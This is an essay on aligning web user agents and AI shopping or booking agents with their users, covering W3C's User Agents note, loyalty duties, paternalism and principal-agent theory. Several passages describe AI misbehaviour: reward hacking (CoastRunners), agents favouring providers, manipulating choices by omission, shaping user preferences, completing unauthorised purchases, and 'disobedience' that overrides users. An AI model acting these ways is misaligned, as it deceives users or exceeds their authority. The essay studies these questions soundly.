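# Aligning Web Agents with the People They Act For

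## What a web user agent is and what it owes its user

A web user agent is software that deals with websites on behalf of a person, its *user*. The most familiar kind is the web browser, which fetches a page from another computer, displays it and sends back what the user clicks or types. A newer kind, built on language models, can search, compare, fill in forms and pay without a person at the keyboard. With either kind, the user may want something different from what the company that runs the website or the company that makes the software wants. A user agent is *aligned* with its user when its choices follow the user's interests, within what the user has authorised, even where another party would gain from a different choice.

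The term "user agent" is older than the web. Engineers have called email programs "mail user agents" since at least the late 1980s, according to *User Agents* (2026), a document from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's technical standards. The specifications of HTTP, the protocol by which browsers and sites exchange pages, use "user agent" for the browser's role. Mark Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users* (2020) explains what that role achieves. Without it, anyone who wanted to use an online service would have to download that service's own program and trust it with everything on the computer. A browser gives the site little more than a confined space in which to show content and run code. Because public standards define the role, several companies can fill it, and a user who distrusts one browser can switch to another fairly easily. Nottingham contrasts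 this with internet-connected household devices, many of which still work only with the manufacturer's own opaque software. He concedes that a handful of browsers represent a very diverse public imperfectly.

### Users before everybody else

A rule about whose needs come first entered web standards in 2007. *Priority of Constituencies* (Kardell, 2026) traces it to five people who drafted design principles for what became HTML5, taking up a suggestion by David Baron. *The Priority of Constituencies Needs a Rewrite* (Notarte, 2023) quotes the wording in W3C's HTML Design Principles. When interests conflict, burdens on users weigh most, followed by burdens on people who write web pages, companies that build browsers, and people who write the specification, with theoretical purity last. In 2020, W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how well new features fit with the rest of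 the web, added the rule to W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020), where its shortest form is "always put user needs above all".

This ranking of interests has never worked as an absolute, since it does not fund the work needed to follow it. The TAG concedes in its own text that browser makers have a limited number of engineers. Kardell gives the example of mathematical notation on web pages. Users and authors would both gain from good support for it, but browser companies do not sit on the working group, and volunteers and outside sponsors have done nearly all the work.

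Nottingham wrote his document, RFC 8890, for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee concerned with the design of the internet's protocols. It represents the board's consensus but is not a standard. The board argues that when end users' interests conflict with those of other parties, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers agree on those protocols, should favour the end users. The first reason is that each design decision makes some uses easy and others hard, so engineers who believe they are settling technical matters are partly deciding who has power over whom. The second is practical: users will stop trusting the process if vendors appear to have captured it, and the internet depends on people using it. Nottingham defines end users as the people whose activities the protocols support, including those whom software represents. He also includes people affected by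 a system they don't use, such as someone in a photograph that the system processes.

Both rules address people who write standards, who can spend months weighing browser makers' convenience against everyone's privacy. Neither rule settles which hotel a program should pick for one person. RFC 8890 also lists sellers among its end users, so the hotelier may have some claim to the same priority.

### How an autonomous agent books a room

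An *autonomous agent* is a user agent, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. People have wanted such agents since at least the 1990s. Gandon (2026) recalls a product from about 1996, the AgentWare Web Researcher, whose users described a topic in ordinary language and then sent a cartoon dog to search the web overnight. That product was only a search tool, whereas today's agents can also make purchases.

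Suppose a person asks such an agent to book three nights in a Lisbon hotel for at most 450 euros. The language model takes in text, and often images, but produces only text, so an ordinary program has to operate the browser for it. This program sends the model the person's request, a list of the actions it may take, a record of the steps so far, and the current page, either as a screenshot or as text with the buttons and fields numbered. The model outputs an action, such as typing "Lisbon" into field 3. The program performs that action in the browser, waits for the page to change, and sends the model the result. This repeats until the model returns a message that the task is finished or a question for the person, or until the program stops the process. One booking can take dozens of rounds.

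The model receives the user's request and the web page as the same kind of input, so it can sometimes treat a sentence planted on the page as an instruction. Its preference for one hotel over another comes from its training, the standing instructions from the company running the agent, the user's few words, and the order and wording of what the page shows. No line of code specifies that preference, so an engineer cannot look up how the agent weighs a quiet street against a free breakfast the way they can look up whether a browser blocks a certain cookie.

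A person booking a hotel in a browser sees the forty results, the small "sponsored" label on the first two, the pre-ticked box for travel insurance, and the cancellation terms. The browser may protect her from these things well or badly, but she makes the choice. An autonomous agent reads the pages for her and may report only that it has booked three nights for 438 euros. She can't tell from this whether an equally good room was available for 395, whether the price includes insurance, or whether a city tax at the front desk will take the total past 450. Many agents ask for confirmation before paying, which lets her reject the room the agent chose but shows her little about the rooms it passed over.

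Several parties have a financial interest in that line. The *provider* is the company that runs the agent and offers it to the user. It wants her business, wants to keep its computing costs down, and may have arrangements of its own with some of the sites. The model developer trained the language model and is often the same company as the provider. When it is not, its training still shapes the choice of hotel, although it may never deal with the traveller. The hotel wants to fill its rooms at a good rate, and would usually prefer that she book on its own website, where it pays no commission. The booking *platform*, a large site standing between travellers and hotels, depends on that commission and wants her to book there instead. The advertiser, quite possibly a rival hotel, has paid for a place near the top of the results. Now that a model reads the page instead of a person, the advertiser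 has a strong incentive to find out what influences the model's choices.

### The TAG's note on user agents

Browser makers and standards bodies settled questions of this kind slowly, through standards. Nottingham's later essay *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026) describes the result as a collective bargain. Any one user has far less leverage than a site, so these groups set the terms publicly, and the same terms apply to every user. He adds that the browser is also an agent for sites. In his view, AI agents have no such role. Nobody has agreed on what an AI agent does and does not do, so its user has little assurance, beyond contract and product liability law, that it works for her.

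The closest thing to a general account of a web user agent's role is *User Agents*, which W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) published on 22 October 2026. The TAG had published a first draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), on 27 November 2025 and a revision, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), dated 24 August 2026. *User Agents* is a Group Note, so neither W3C nor its Members endorse it. The TAG intends the duties in it to take effect through the standards that user agents implement, not as standalone requirements. The TAG named regulators and policymakers among the intended readers, along with developers of user agents and websites, when it announced the first draft in W3C's *Group Note Draft*.

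The duties themselves come from W3C's *Privacy Principles*, a Statement of 15 May 2025. Unlike a Note, a Statement is endorsed by W3C and its Members. *Privacy Principles* calls for a user agent "to align fully with the person using it" and to work exclusively in that person's interest. It lists four duties, one more than the Note. The additional duty is discretion, meaning care in how the agent discloses the personal data it manages. The Note has no separate heading for discretion and treats the limiting of data under protection. So the industry's main standards body has endorsed the general idea that a user agent owes its user loyalty, but not the TAG's account of how that idea extends to AI.

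The Note defines a user agent as any software that interacts with external websites on behalf of its user, whether it displays their content or performs actions that the user has requested or authorised. The clause about actions was added after the first draft. W3C lists search engines, voice assistants and generative AI systems as examples. The AI systems qualify whether they summarise pages, help a person navigate a site or act on it automatically, so an agent that books a hotel is a user agent.

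Most of the boundary cases concern phone apps. Many apps open web links in their own window, called an *in-app browser*. If that window can load pages from anywhere on the web, it is a user agent, whatever the rest of the app is. A *WebView* is a component that a phone's operating system gives developers for displaying web content. It is not a user agent on its own, because many apps use it only to show their own pages. The duties fall on the app that embeds it, if any part of that app browses the outside web. An app showing its own content may act on its own behalf, provided its users know what to expect from each part of the app. But if the app makes it hard to tell its own content from other people's, for instance by showing external pages with no address bar, W3C expects it to fulfill the duties for its own content too.

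The first duty is *protection*. Visiting a page should be safe, and the agent should reveal no more about its user than is necessary and consistent with her preferences. In the Note's example, a browser fails in this duty if it sends a shared identifying cookie to content embedded on unrelated sites, because browser makers know how to prevent this. Revealing a stable network address is not a failure, because browsers cannot currently avoid it. What counts as a failure therefore depends on what other user agents have shown to be feasible. Defences against hostile pages are much less settled for AI agents, so for now the duty is rather weak in their case.

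*Honesty* has grown the most between versions. In November 2025 it was a short paragraph saying that the agent should explain to the user what is going on, in terms she is likely to understand, at suitable moments. The August draft required the agent to communicate the actions it takes on the user's behalf and their consequences. In October the TAG added that when an agent acts in ways the user cannot readily observe, it gives her "meaningful visibility" into the sources it relied on, the actions it took and the outcomes. The illustration is still a browser that persuades people to hand over account details and then quietly uses them for advertising, but the added sentence closely fits the Lisbon booking. A report of only "438 euros, booked" would not meet it, because the user would not learn where the agent looked. How much would be enough is harder to say. A log of sixty page loads is complete,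 but almost nobody would read it. The *Privacy Principles* offer some help. In them, W3C says that honesty does not allow relevant information to be hidden in complex legal notices, and a long enough log has much the same effect.

*Loyalty* means putting the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including those of the company that makes the agent. The TAG's main example is Encrypted Media Extensions, a copy-restriction system. Around 2012 browser makers feared that film and music companies would keep their work off the web unless browsers could make copying technically difficult, so they agreed to ship the system. A browser may therefore refuse to help its user copy a file she has received. W3C defends this as a *credible commitment*, in which the user accepts a restriction because the site would not otherwise provide the service. The restriction covers only that service, not her other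 data, settings or choices. The TAG acknowledges that many people think the bargain was a mistake, but answers that a bad bargain breaches loyalty only if the agent was not putting its users first.

The idea of a commitment applies imperfectly to hotels. A traveller who books a non-refundable rate accepts a restriction in return for a lower price, and an agent would not be disloyal if it declined to help her get out of it later. But the TAG adds that the user must remain able to abandon the service with no further consequences. A film service can easily meet that condition, but it is not clear that a hotel does if it charges the full price for a no-show.

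The text on payment has changed in a way that matters more for AI agents than for browsers, which are mostly free to use. Both drafts allowed a loyal agent to collect payment as long as the payment was fair and agreed in advance. The October text drops that condition but is firmer about the duty. Under it, an agent may collect payment without compromising its loyalty, and payment never changes whom the agent owes loyalty to, even when the user accepted the arrangement passively, as with a pre-installed default. A provider that takes a cut from hotels could read this as permission, as long as the cut doesn't affect the agent's choice, but the user cannot see whether it does.

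The TAG has extended the definition of a user agent to software that acts, but so far it has illustrated the duties only with things that browsers do. The Note's eleven worked examples cover cookies, permissions, file access, warning labels, and the export of bookmarks and passwords, and none has an agent choosing between two sellers.

### A shop's own assistant

A booking platform's own chat assistant is a useful test of the definition because it looks just like a user agent to a visitor. She types the same sentence about Lisbon, and it searches, recommends and books. The minutes of a November 2025 session on AI agents (W3C, 2025) record one speaker describing both arrangements, first an agent placed in front of a shopping site to simplify buying, then an agent attached to the browser. He asked what a user agent's duties are when discussing the second.

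The Note's definition supports the same conclusion. An assistant that searches only the platform's listings does not interact with websites outside itself, so it is not a user agent. The platform may therefore run it for the platform's own benefit, for example by putting the rooms with the highest commission first. The platform would not owe visitors loyalty, but it would still have to give them clear expectations about what the assistant is.

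Suppose the assistant finds nothing under 450 euros on the platform, so it opens the websites of three Lisbon hotels and looks there. The part of it that browses those sites is a user agent and owes the duties. If the conversation doesn't mark which rooms are the platform's and which come from outside, the line between internal and external content is arguably too faint, and the duties apply to the platform's own listings as well. The TAG framed this rule around apps that show no address bar, and a chat window never has one. The platform could keep its own listings free of the duties by labelling where each room comes from. It could also tell the assistant never to look elsewhere, which would make the assistant less helpful but leave it with fewer duties to its visitor.

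Whether software counts as a user agent under this definition depends on whose website the content is on, not on who pays whom. A search engine is a user agent even though hotels pay to appear in its results, and so is a general-purpose assistant whose provider earns commission from one platform. This seems like the right way to draft the definition. If the test were whether the software really acts "on behalf of" the visitor, a phrase the TAG leaves undefined, a company could escape the duties by being disloyal from the start. The drawback is for visitors, who need the same advice from an assistant whether or not it counts as a user agent, and may not know whether it does.

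### What the duties leave open

A duty of loyalty requires an agent to put its user's interests first but does not specify what those interests are. The Lisbon traveller set a limit of 450 euros but did not say whether she wants the cheapest room or the best one within it, or how far she is willing to walk. The *Privacy Principles* offer one standard, that a shortcut improves a person's autonomy when it lies closer to what she would have decided with unlimited time and intellectual ability, but the agent has no record of that decision to consult. In the same document, W3C expects user agents sometimes to protect people from themselves by slowing down or preventing a dangerous choice, so her interests and her instructions can conflict. Nottingham acknowledged in RFC 8890 that the IETF has no unique insight into what is good for end users. He wrote that each working group has to discuss what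 counts as harm to them and reach consensus, which an agent cannot do in the middle of a booking.

It is just as unclear how anyone would hold software to the duty. Suppose the agent books a room at 445 euros when an equally good one was available for 410. On the TAG's account of a bad bargain, this is disloyal only if the agent was not putting its user first, and one booking will not show whether it was. The *Privacy Principles* set a stricter test. Processing that benefits someone else can be disloyal merely because it potentially conflicts with the user's interest, but applying this test requires knowing who benefited. For browsers, an early editor's draft by the W3C TAG relied on the market, expecting researchers to expose hostile behaviour and users to leave. The published versions omit that passage. Flanagan (2026), in *The W3C TAG Meeting in London, March 2026*, reports that the group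 asked how vendors should answer for choices that depart from the duties. The text the group finished seven months later contains no mechanism for this and does not define the user's interests.

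## What counts as the user's interest

Loyalty to a user requires some account of what is good for her, and the web's standards bodies have not supplied one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a machine could follow on a person's behalf: her instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her well-being, and moral values. The paper is about AI in general, but it mostly discusses one person directing one machine, so its list fits the traveller who wants three nights in Lisbon for at most 450 euros.

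### From instructions to values

An agent aligned with *instructions* does what its user tells it to. Taken literally, the Lisbon request allows three non-consecutive nights in a hotel beside the runway, at 449 euros before city tax. Gabriel's example is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximise its score kept going in circles and never finished the race. Hardly anyone can write down everything she cares about, so a literal agent pursues an approximation, and the result that fits it best can be terrible for the user.

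An agent aligned with *expressed intentions* does what the user means. It would look for three consecutive nights, count the tax towards the 450 euros and avoid hotels near the runway. The traveller said none of this, but a human assistant would infer it from knowing how people travel, and Gabriel expects that a machine may need a comparable grasp of culture and institutions. Even so, a user's intentions don't cover every detail. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as parts of partial plans whose details people fill in later. The traveller has formed no intention about breakfast, so the agent has none to discover. Her intention may also rest on a mistake, for instance about which hotel is near her conference.

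*Revealed preferences* are the preferences that a person's behaviour shows. If the traveller's last five hotels were all next to railway stations, the agent books one next to a station. Such data is easy to get, and economists have studied it for a long time. But many sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour. She may dislike taxis, or her employer may have held its meetings near stations, and these explanations would lead the agent to book different rooms in Lisbon. Gabriel's deeper objections are that people prefer some things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and adapt their wishes to what they have been able to get. For example, someone who could only afford dormitories will seem from her bookings to enjoy them.

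Gabriel's fourth candidate is *informed preferences*, under which the agent does what the user would want if she were rational and informed. Suppose the agent has read reviews, which the user has not, that mention building work at seven each morning beside the hotel she would otherwise pick. The agent books a different hotel. W3C's test for a good shortcut is a version of this standard. Nobody can observe informed preferences, so the agent has to correct the preferences it does observe, which requires judging what counts as a mistake. Gabriel adds, following Hume, that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly and still have any goal, including harming herself.

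Under *well-being*, the agent does what is objectively best for the user. It might refuse her a room above a nightclub because she sleeps badly, even though she likes nightclubs, or tell her she would be better off keeping the 450 euros. How far this differs from following preferences depends on what well-being is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length report by Gabriel and many co-authors, distinguishes three theories. Hedonists equate well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists equate it with getting what one wants, which brings the agent back to following preferences of some kind. Objective-list theorists name goods, such as knowledge and close relationships, that improve a life whatever the person feels about them, so someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Well-being is also hard to measure. Even towards the end of life, health may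 be a poor guide to it. In one study the report cites, illness accounted for only 20 percent of the variation in how well people said they were.

The last candidate is *values*. An agent aligned with them does what is morally right by the standards of its user or of her society. It might pass over a hotel that underpays its cleaners, even if the traveller never asked about cleaners. Gabriel favours this approach because moral principles can combine the other standards. Under Mill's harm principle, for example, a person may direct her agent as she likes unless this would harm somebody else. The approach requires choosing whose values the agent should follow. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on a written set of principles as ways to make that choice. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a summary by their research group, MINT,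 they found that none of these gives a model adequate justification or political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree.

### Three harder requests

In Lisbon most of these standards lead to much the same room. Other requests separate them.

A woman asks her agent to renew her subscription to a newspaper she has not opened for eleven months. She has asked for renewal and intends it. Her behaviour is ambiguous, since she has stopped reading the paper but has paid for it three years in a row. If she has forgotten how little she reads it, she might cancel if reminded. But some people pay for newspapers they seldom open because they want them to exist, and if she is one of them, renewing would serve her values. Her well-being hardly depends on the choice unless she is short of money. The agent would be guessing if it chose for her, but it can mention the eleven months and let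 her decide.

A man who has said he wants to stop gambling asks his agent to put 50 euros on a football match. His instruction, his present intention and his betting history all favour placing the bet. More information may not change what he wants, because he may already know the odds. The informed-preference standard counts against the bet only if being rational includes keeping to one's considered plans, which is a stronger notion of rationality than Hume's. On almost any objective account of well-being, the agent should not place the bet. Much also depends on how he said he wanted to stop. If he told the agent to refuse his bets, it has two conflicting instructions from him and must decide which has authority. If he only mentioned his resolution while asking about something else, he gave no instruction to refuse, and an agent that refuses is acting on its own view of his good.

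Suppose a shopper asks for the cheapest kettle on sale. In the past two years she has bought four cheap appliances, returned two and left an angry review of a third. Her purchases and returns point to opposite preferences, so a designer who wants to follow revealed preferences must decide which behaviour counts. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training an agent to give a higher rank to the item a user bought, on the assumption that this will serve her needs better. The agent also learns from what users say next in the conversation. If it learned from this shopper's purchases alone, it would recommend a fifth cheap appliance. An agent serving her informed preferences would probably choose a better kettle, but it does not know whether she has less money this month or wants the kettle for a holiday flat.

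### The argument for informed interests

All three cases tempt the agent to do something other than what the user said. The argument for letting it do so runs as follows:

1. A user gives an instruction as a means to some end of her own.
2. Instructions often miss that end, because she lacks information, reasons badly or leaves things out.
3. The agent can sometimes tell that an instruction misses her end, and can tell what she would have chosen with better information.
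4. The agent owes loyalty to the user, not to her words.
5. So when her words and her informed choice diverge, the agent should act on her informed choice.

The first two premises are hard to deny, and the fourth only restates the duty. The third is an empirical claim, true of some agents on some occasions. But even if all four hold, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that knowing what someone would choose gives you permission to choose it for them. In ordinary life it usually doesn't. A friend who knows that you will prefer the fish can tell you so, but isn't entitled to call the waiter back and change your order.

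The charge of paternalism challenges that missing premise. The weaker form of the objection is that agents will often be wrong about people, and the stronger form is that being right would not be enough. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends the stronger form by drawing on the law of fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must act for someone else's benefit. He imagines a developer that makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because it believes this is better for them. The developer expects to lose business and announces the change in advance with its reasons, so nobody can accuse it of greed or concealment. Lange still finds a breach of good faith, because users never authorised the developer to act on its own view of what is good for them. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently and profitably, but according to her own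 ideology.

His argument is about changes to an assistant that people already rely on. He allows developers wide latitude in the original design because users sign up for the system as it is. The other side can therefore reply that if a provider openly sells an agent that blocks bad purchases, and a shopper chooses it for that reason, she has given the missing permission herself.

Defenders of informed interests can also reply that an informed preference is still the user's own, so an agent that acts on it imposes nothing. This reply is weak, because the user has never held that preference and the agent is acting on its estimate of it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from records of what they do, concedes that AI outputs often sound authoritative and so hide the subjective judgements behind them. A better reply is that respect for a person's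 autonomy includes respect for her earlier decisions. The gambler who told his agent to refuse his bets was exercising control over his own life, and an agent that gives in at the first request makes that kind of control impossible.

One can also reply that interference comes in degrees, as Erickson (2026) does in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*. He argues that the companies behind conversational agents should have a fiduciary duty to act in users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do. An agent bound to protect a user's health might refuse to advise her on the best vape, but Erickson thinks that would fail to respect her. He wants the agent to be an adviser rather than a "moral authority". It would provide the information, warn of the risks, and suggest a helpline to someone who shows clear signs of problem gambling. It would refuse requests such as those for advice on self-harm or for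 help with illegal or highly unethical acts. For cases in between, he suggests asking how severe and how likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. He does not say how to weigh these factors, and he admits that "best interest" may mean different things in different cultures.

Erickson's examples of a permissive agent involve giving information, while a web agent also carries out the transaction. A man who is told where he can bet must still take several steps before he can lose money, and an agent that places the bet takes those steps for him. However, if the agent declines to bet, he can still open the betting site himself, whereas an agent that buys a more expensive kettle against the shopper's instructions has spent her money. Refusing to act is therefore a milder form of paternalism than substituting a different act, at least while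 people can still easily do these things without an agent.

### Clicks, and preferences the agent creates

An agent that has its user's permission still has to know what she would want, and its evidence is usually her past behaviour. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In the model, a user can spend long sessions on a platform and get very little from them, and the platform can keep raising her engagement until she abruptly quits. More engagement can also mean more benefit, depending on how the platform changes what it shows, so the platform cannot tell from engagement figures alone whether she is better off.

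*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows how much work it can take for a user to correct such a system. In its model, a reflective part of the person decides whether to start a session and an impulsive part decides how long it lasts. In the paper's example, a listener picks a track to work to and the platform plays on automatically. The platform gains from every extra track, but she benefits only from calm music. Suppose that a session of lively music lasts twelve tracks, a session of calm music lasts four, and she always accepts calm music. If she accepts lively music a fraction *f* of the time, each offer of it earns the platform an average of 12*f* tracks, compared with 4 for calm music. The platform switches to calm music only when 12*f* is less than 4, so she has to turn down lively music more than two-thirds of the time. In general, *f* must fall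 below the length of the calm session divided by the length of the lively one, so the longer lively music keeps her listening against her better judgement, the more often she has to refuse it.

Clicks on hotel sites are equally poor evidence of what the traveller wants. She may click on rooftop pools for fun, and on the first listing because it is first. Autonomous agents make her history even less informative. Once an agent has booked her last six hotels, her history consists largely of the agent's choices, and shows only that she didn't cancel them.

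An agent can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. Most methods for aligning AI assume that what a person wants stays fixed. If it doesn't, an agent trained to satisfy her can improve its score either by finding better options or by making her easier to please, and training can reward the second without anyone intending it. Suppose the agent keeps booking one hotel chain because its website is easy to operate, and after two years the traveller asks for that chain by name. The agent serves her well by her present tastes but has served her badly by her original ones, yet holding her to those for ever would deny her the right to change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change, and found that every one either tended towards unwanted influence or made the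 AI too cautious. They found that choosing how far ahead an agent optimises can partly reduce the influence, but they doubt that a straightforward solution exists.

People often need help to form a preference, so forbidding agents to influence users would not work. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. Examples led to an answer 85 percent of the time, and explanations did so 75 percent of the time. They also built a benchmark in which simulated shoppers recognise the right item only if the agent has taught them what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had the shopper's complete preferences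 from the start. When it had to converse with the shopper for five turns, the pair chose correctly 27.6 percent of the time.

The benchmark gives each simulated shopper a fixed target, taken from a real person's recorded choices, so an agent can help her discover what she wants or fail to, but it can't talk her into wanting something else, as it could with a real person. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's conscious deliberation, from manipulation, which covertly undermines her decision. An agent that tells the traveller a street is noisy is persuading her, while one that leaves the cheaper quiet hotels out of the summary so that she settles on a more expensive one is manipulating her. The paper also reports that current frameworks can't reliably tell support, persuasion and manipulation apart in agents' behaviour. Asking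 users whether they are satisfied wouldn't always expose the problem either, because people adapt. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions a study in which people using deliberately degraded versions of a search system succeeded as often as those using the original, having learned to work around the faults.

### Four parties instead of two

Most of these standards cover only the user and her agent. In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that alignment involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They use "developer" for both the provider and the company that trained the model. They call an assistant aligned with its user if, when she asks it to benefit her, it does so in the way she expects. Full alignment also requires that the assistant not favour one party disproportionately at another's expense.

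Gabriel and Keeling list six ways an assistant can fail by favouring the wrong party. The assistant may pursue its own goals at the expense of the user or society, and the developer may also gain at the expense of either. An agent that steers the traveller to a hotel because the hotel pays its provider has favoured the developer over the user. The user may gain at society's expense, for example if her agent reserves eight refundable rooms and cancels seven on the last day. Society may gain at the user's expense if the agent restricts her freedom too much for some collective goal. Two further failures harm the user or society without benefiting anyone, as when a fault makes the agent book the wrong month for the traveller. Gabriel and Keeling do not count it as misalignment when a user gains at the developer's expense. An assistant that protects privacy so strongly that its developer cannot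 make money may be a commercial failure without being a moral one.

This account explains why an agent can be too loyal, which the user-centred standards do not. Its weak point is the word "disproportionately". Gabriel and Keeling say that intuition will settle many cases and that principles from a fair public process should settle the rest, but no such process has addressed how agents should book hotels. Their four parties also fit the web imperfectly, because the hotel, which the agent deals with directly, is grouped with everyone else under "society".

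Gabriel (2025) takes the account further in *A Matter of Principle?*, a lecture with the same title as an article he and Keeling published that year. He holds that two popular alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that their supporters justify them in the wrong way. He thinks the right target is whatever principles fair processes produce. Schuster and Kilov's doubts apply here too, since an agent in use today has to get its principles from the methods they criticise.

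Lange accepts the four parties but thinks that earlier work has neglected the relationship between developer and user. A developer may keep the power to change an assistant that now behaves well, so aligning the assistant's behaviour is not enough to align the developer's choices. His test is also stricter than Gabriel and Keeling's, which asks whether the developer gained disproportionately. For Lange, a developer whose judgement is conflicted has breached its duty even if no user is worse off. The duties he describes arise only where people come to rely on an assistant over time. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months would meet that condition, but a tool opened once to book a room in Lisbon might not.

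### Follow, warn, and override nothing

Only one position is consistent with most of these arguments. The agent should follow an instruction as its user would reasonably expect it to be read, warn her when it has good grounds to think that the result will harm or disappoint her, and override nothing. It should not obey literally, because nobody expects it to. Her informed preferences and well-being help the agent decide how to fill gaps in an instruction and when a warning is worth her time, but they do not authorise it to act against her word. The warning has to come at the moment of decision because, as Lange points out, people forget a caution they read on signing up, or assume that it doesn't apply to the case in hand. The position does not cover instructions that would harm other people, because the user has no authority to permit that harm.

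What a user would reasonably expect varies from person to person. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had fifteen people judge invented purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. Each played the part of a given shopper and chose the furthest step that the agent could take without asking. Their answers depended on how well the item suited the shopper's tastes, but also on whether the available information settled her main concern, whether she could return or cancel the purchase, and how the price compared with her usual limit. Sixteen language models went ahead with purchases that these people would not have allowed, in some cases after flagging that necessary information was missing. The judges differed from one another, but each was fairly consistent. From 30 to 40 of one person's answers, a simple statistical model predicted the rest with a median score of 0.79,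 though a model trained on someone's answers about clothes did not carry over to hotels. The study shows that software can learn patterns in such expectations, but it is weaker evidence of what real users would allow, because the judges were playing roles with no money of their own at stake.

Several of the writers discussed here would reject the position. Erickson would have the agent refuse some requests outright, and W3C's *Privacy Principles* expect a user agent to sometimes prevent a dangerous choice. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) goes further. Its examples of useful disobedience include an assistant that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. That is appealing if a missing clause could ruin the user, though the assistant has to be right about the clause. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the position's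 foundation, arguing that assistants should follow standards suited to their social role, which everyone affected would negotiate. An agent built that way might often treat the traveller the same way, but her expectations would be only part of what shaped the standard.

Saracay and colleagues' findings raise a less obvious difficulty, since a user who has never heard of a feature has no expectation about it for the agent to meet. The gambler remains the hardest case. If he told his agent to refuse his bets and has not withdrawn that instruction in a calmer moment, the agent can refuse without overriding him. If he only remarked once that he ought to stop, then under this position the agent should remind him of the remark and place the bet if he insists.

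## Acting on incomplete instructions

The Lisbon traveller's request specifies the city, the number of nights and a limit of 450 euros. It does not mention cancellation, so even an agent that interprets her words as she would expect has to decide whether to book a room she cannot cancel. It can choose for her or ask her. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied versions of this choice, usually for employees, contractors or robots, and much of their work applies to web agents.

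### Delegating to software that earns no wage

In economics, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*. The *principal-agent problem* is that the agent may act against the principal's wishes when she cannot easily detect or prevent it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies the theory to language models and lists its usual elements. With *hidden information*, the agent knows more than the principal about its own abilities or efforts. With *hidden action*, it takes risks she would not accept, because she bears most of the consequences. Their aims also differ. For example, a human travel agent who wants to go home early might not mention that his Lisbon contacts are out of date, and might check two hotels but claim to have checked twenty. If he wanted only what his client wanted, he would tell her about the contacts and check all twenty hotels.

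Economists usually try to solve this problem through the agent's pay. An employer who cannot watch an employee can tie his wage to results, though she then gives up part of the gains. Software earns no wage, so bonuses and the threat of dismissal don't influence it. The company running it does earn money, which raises a separate question about loyalty. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since anyone who could describe the right goal could program it in.

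*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that a trained system pursues the goal its designers stated, and that any gap between that goal and what people want works like a conflict of interest. Suppose a provider trains its agent on the share of bookings it completes. The agent scores the same whether or not the room suits the traveller, and it loses points if a question makes her abandon the purchase. It therefore skips the same questions as a human travel agent who wants to leave early, even though it has no such personal motive.

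Hidden action is almost the same problem with AI agents as with human ones. In interviews for *Morae* (2025), a study of agents that operate apps for blind and low-vision people, participants often struggled to tell when or how an agent had completed a task, and its automatic choices often did not match their preferences. Hidden information is also a problem, because users know little about an agent's abilities before they deploy it (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). It seems reasonable to require an AI agent to disclose material information, as the common law requires of human agents, but there is no settled way to establish what a model "knows". *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) expresses doubt that even full access to a model's internal states would allow reliable inferences about its intent.

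The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, teach to the test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for the goals that designers give to AI, even though AI earns no wages. A provider can easily measure the price of a room but can hardly measure how well the traveller sleeps there. If it trains its agent as hard as it can on price, the traveller will get cheap rooms on loud streets.

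When a request is ambiguous, however, the user knows the most important fact that the agent lacks, which here is whether her travel plans are firm.

### Why no instruction is complete

A *complete contingent contract* would specify what the agent must do, and what it receives, in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long held that people can rarely write one. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and covering even those they foresee takes time and effort. A court may not be able to verify some relevant facts. Sometimes the parties leave a point open on purpose until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

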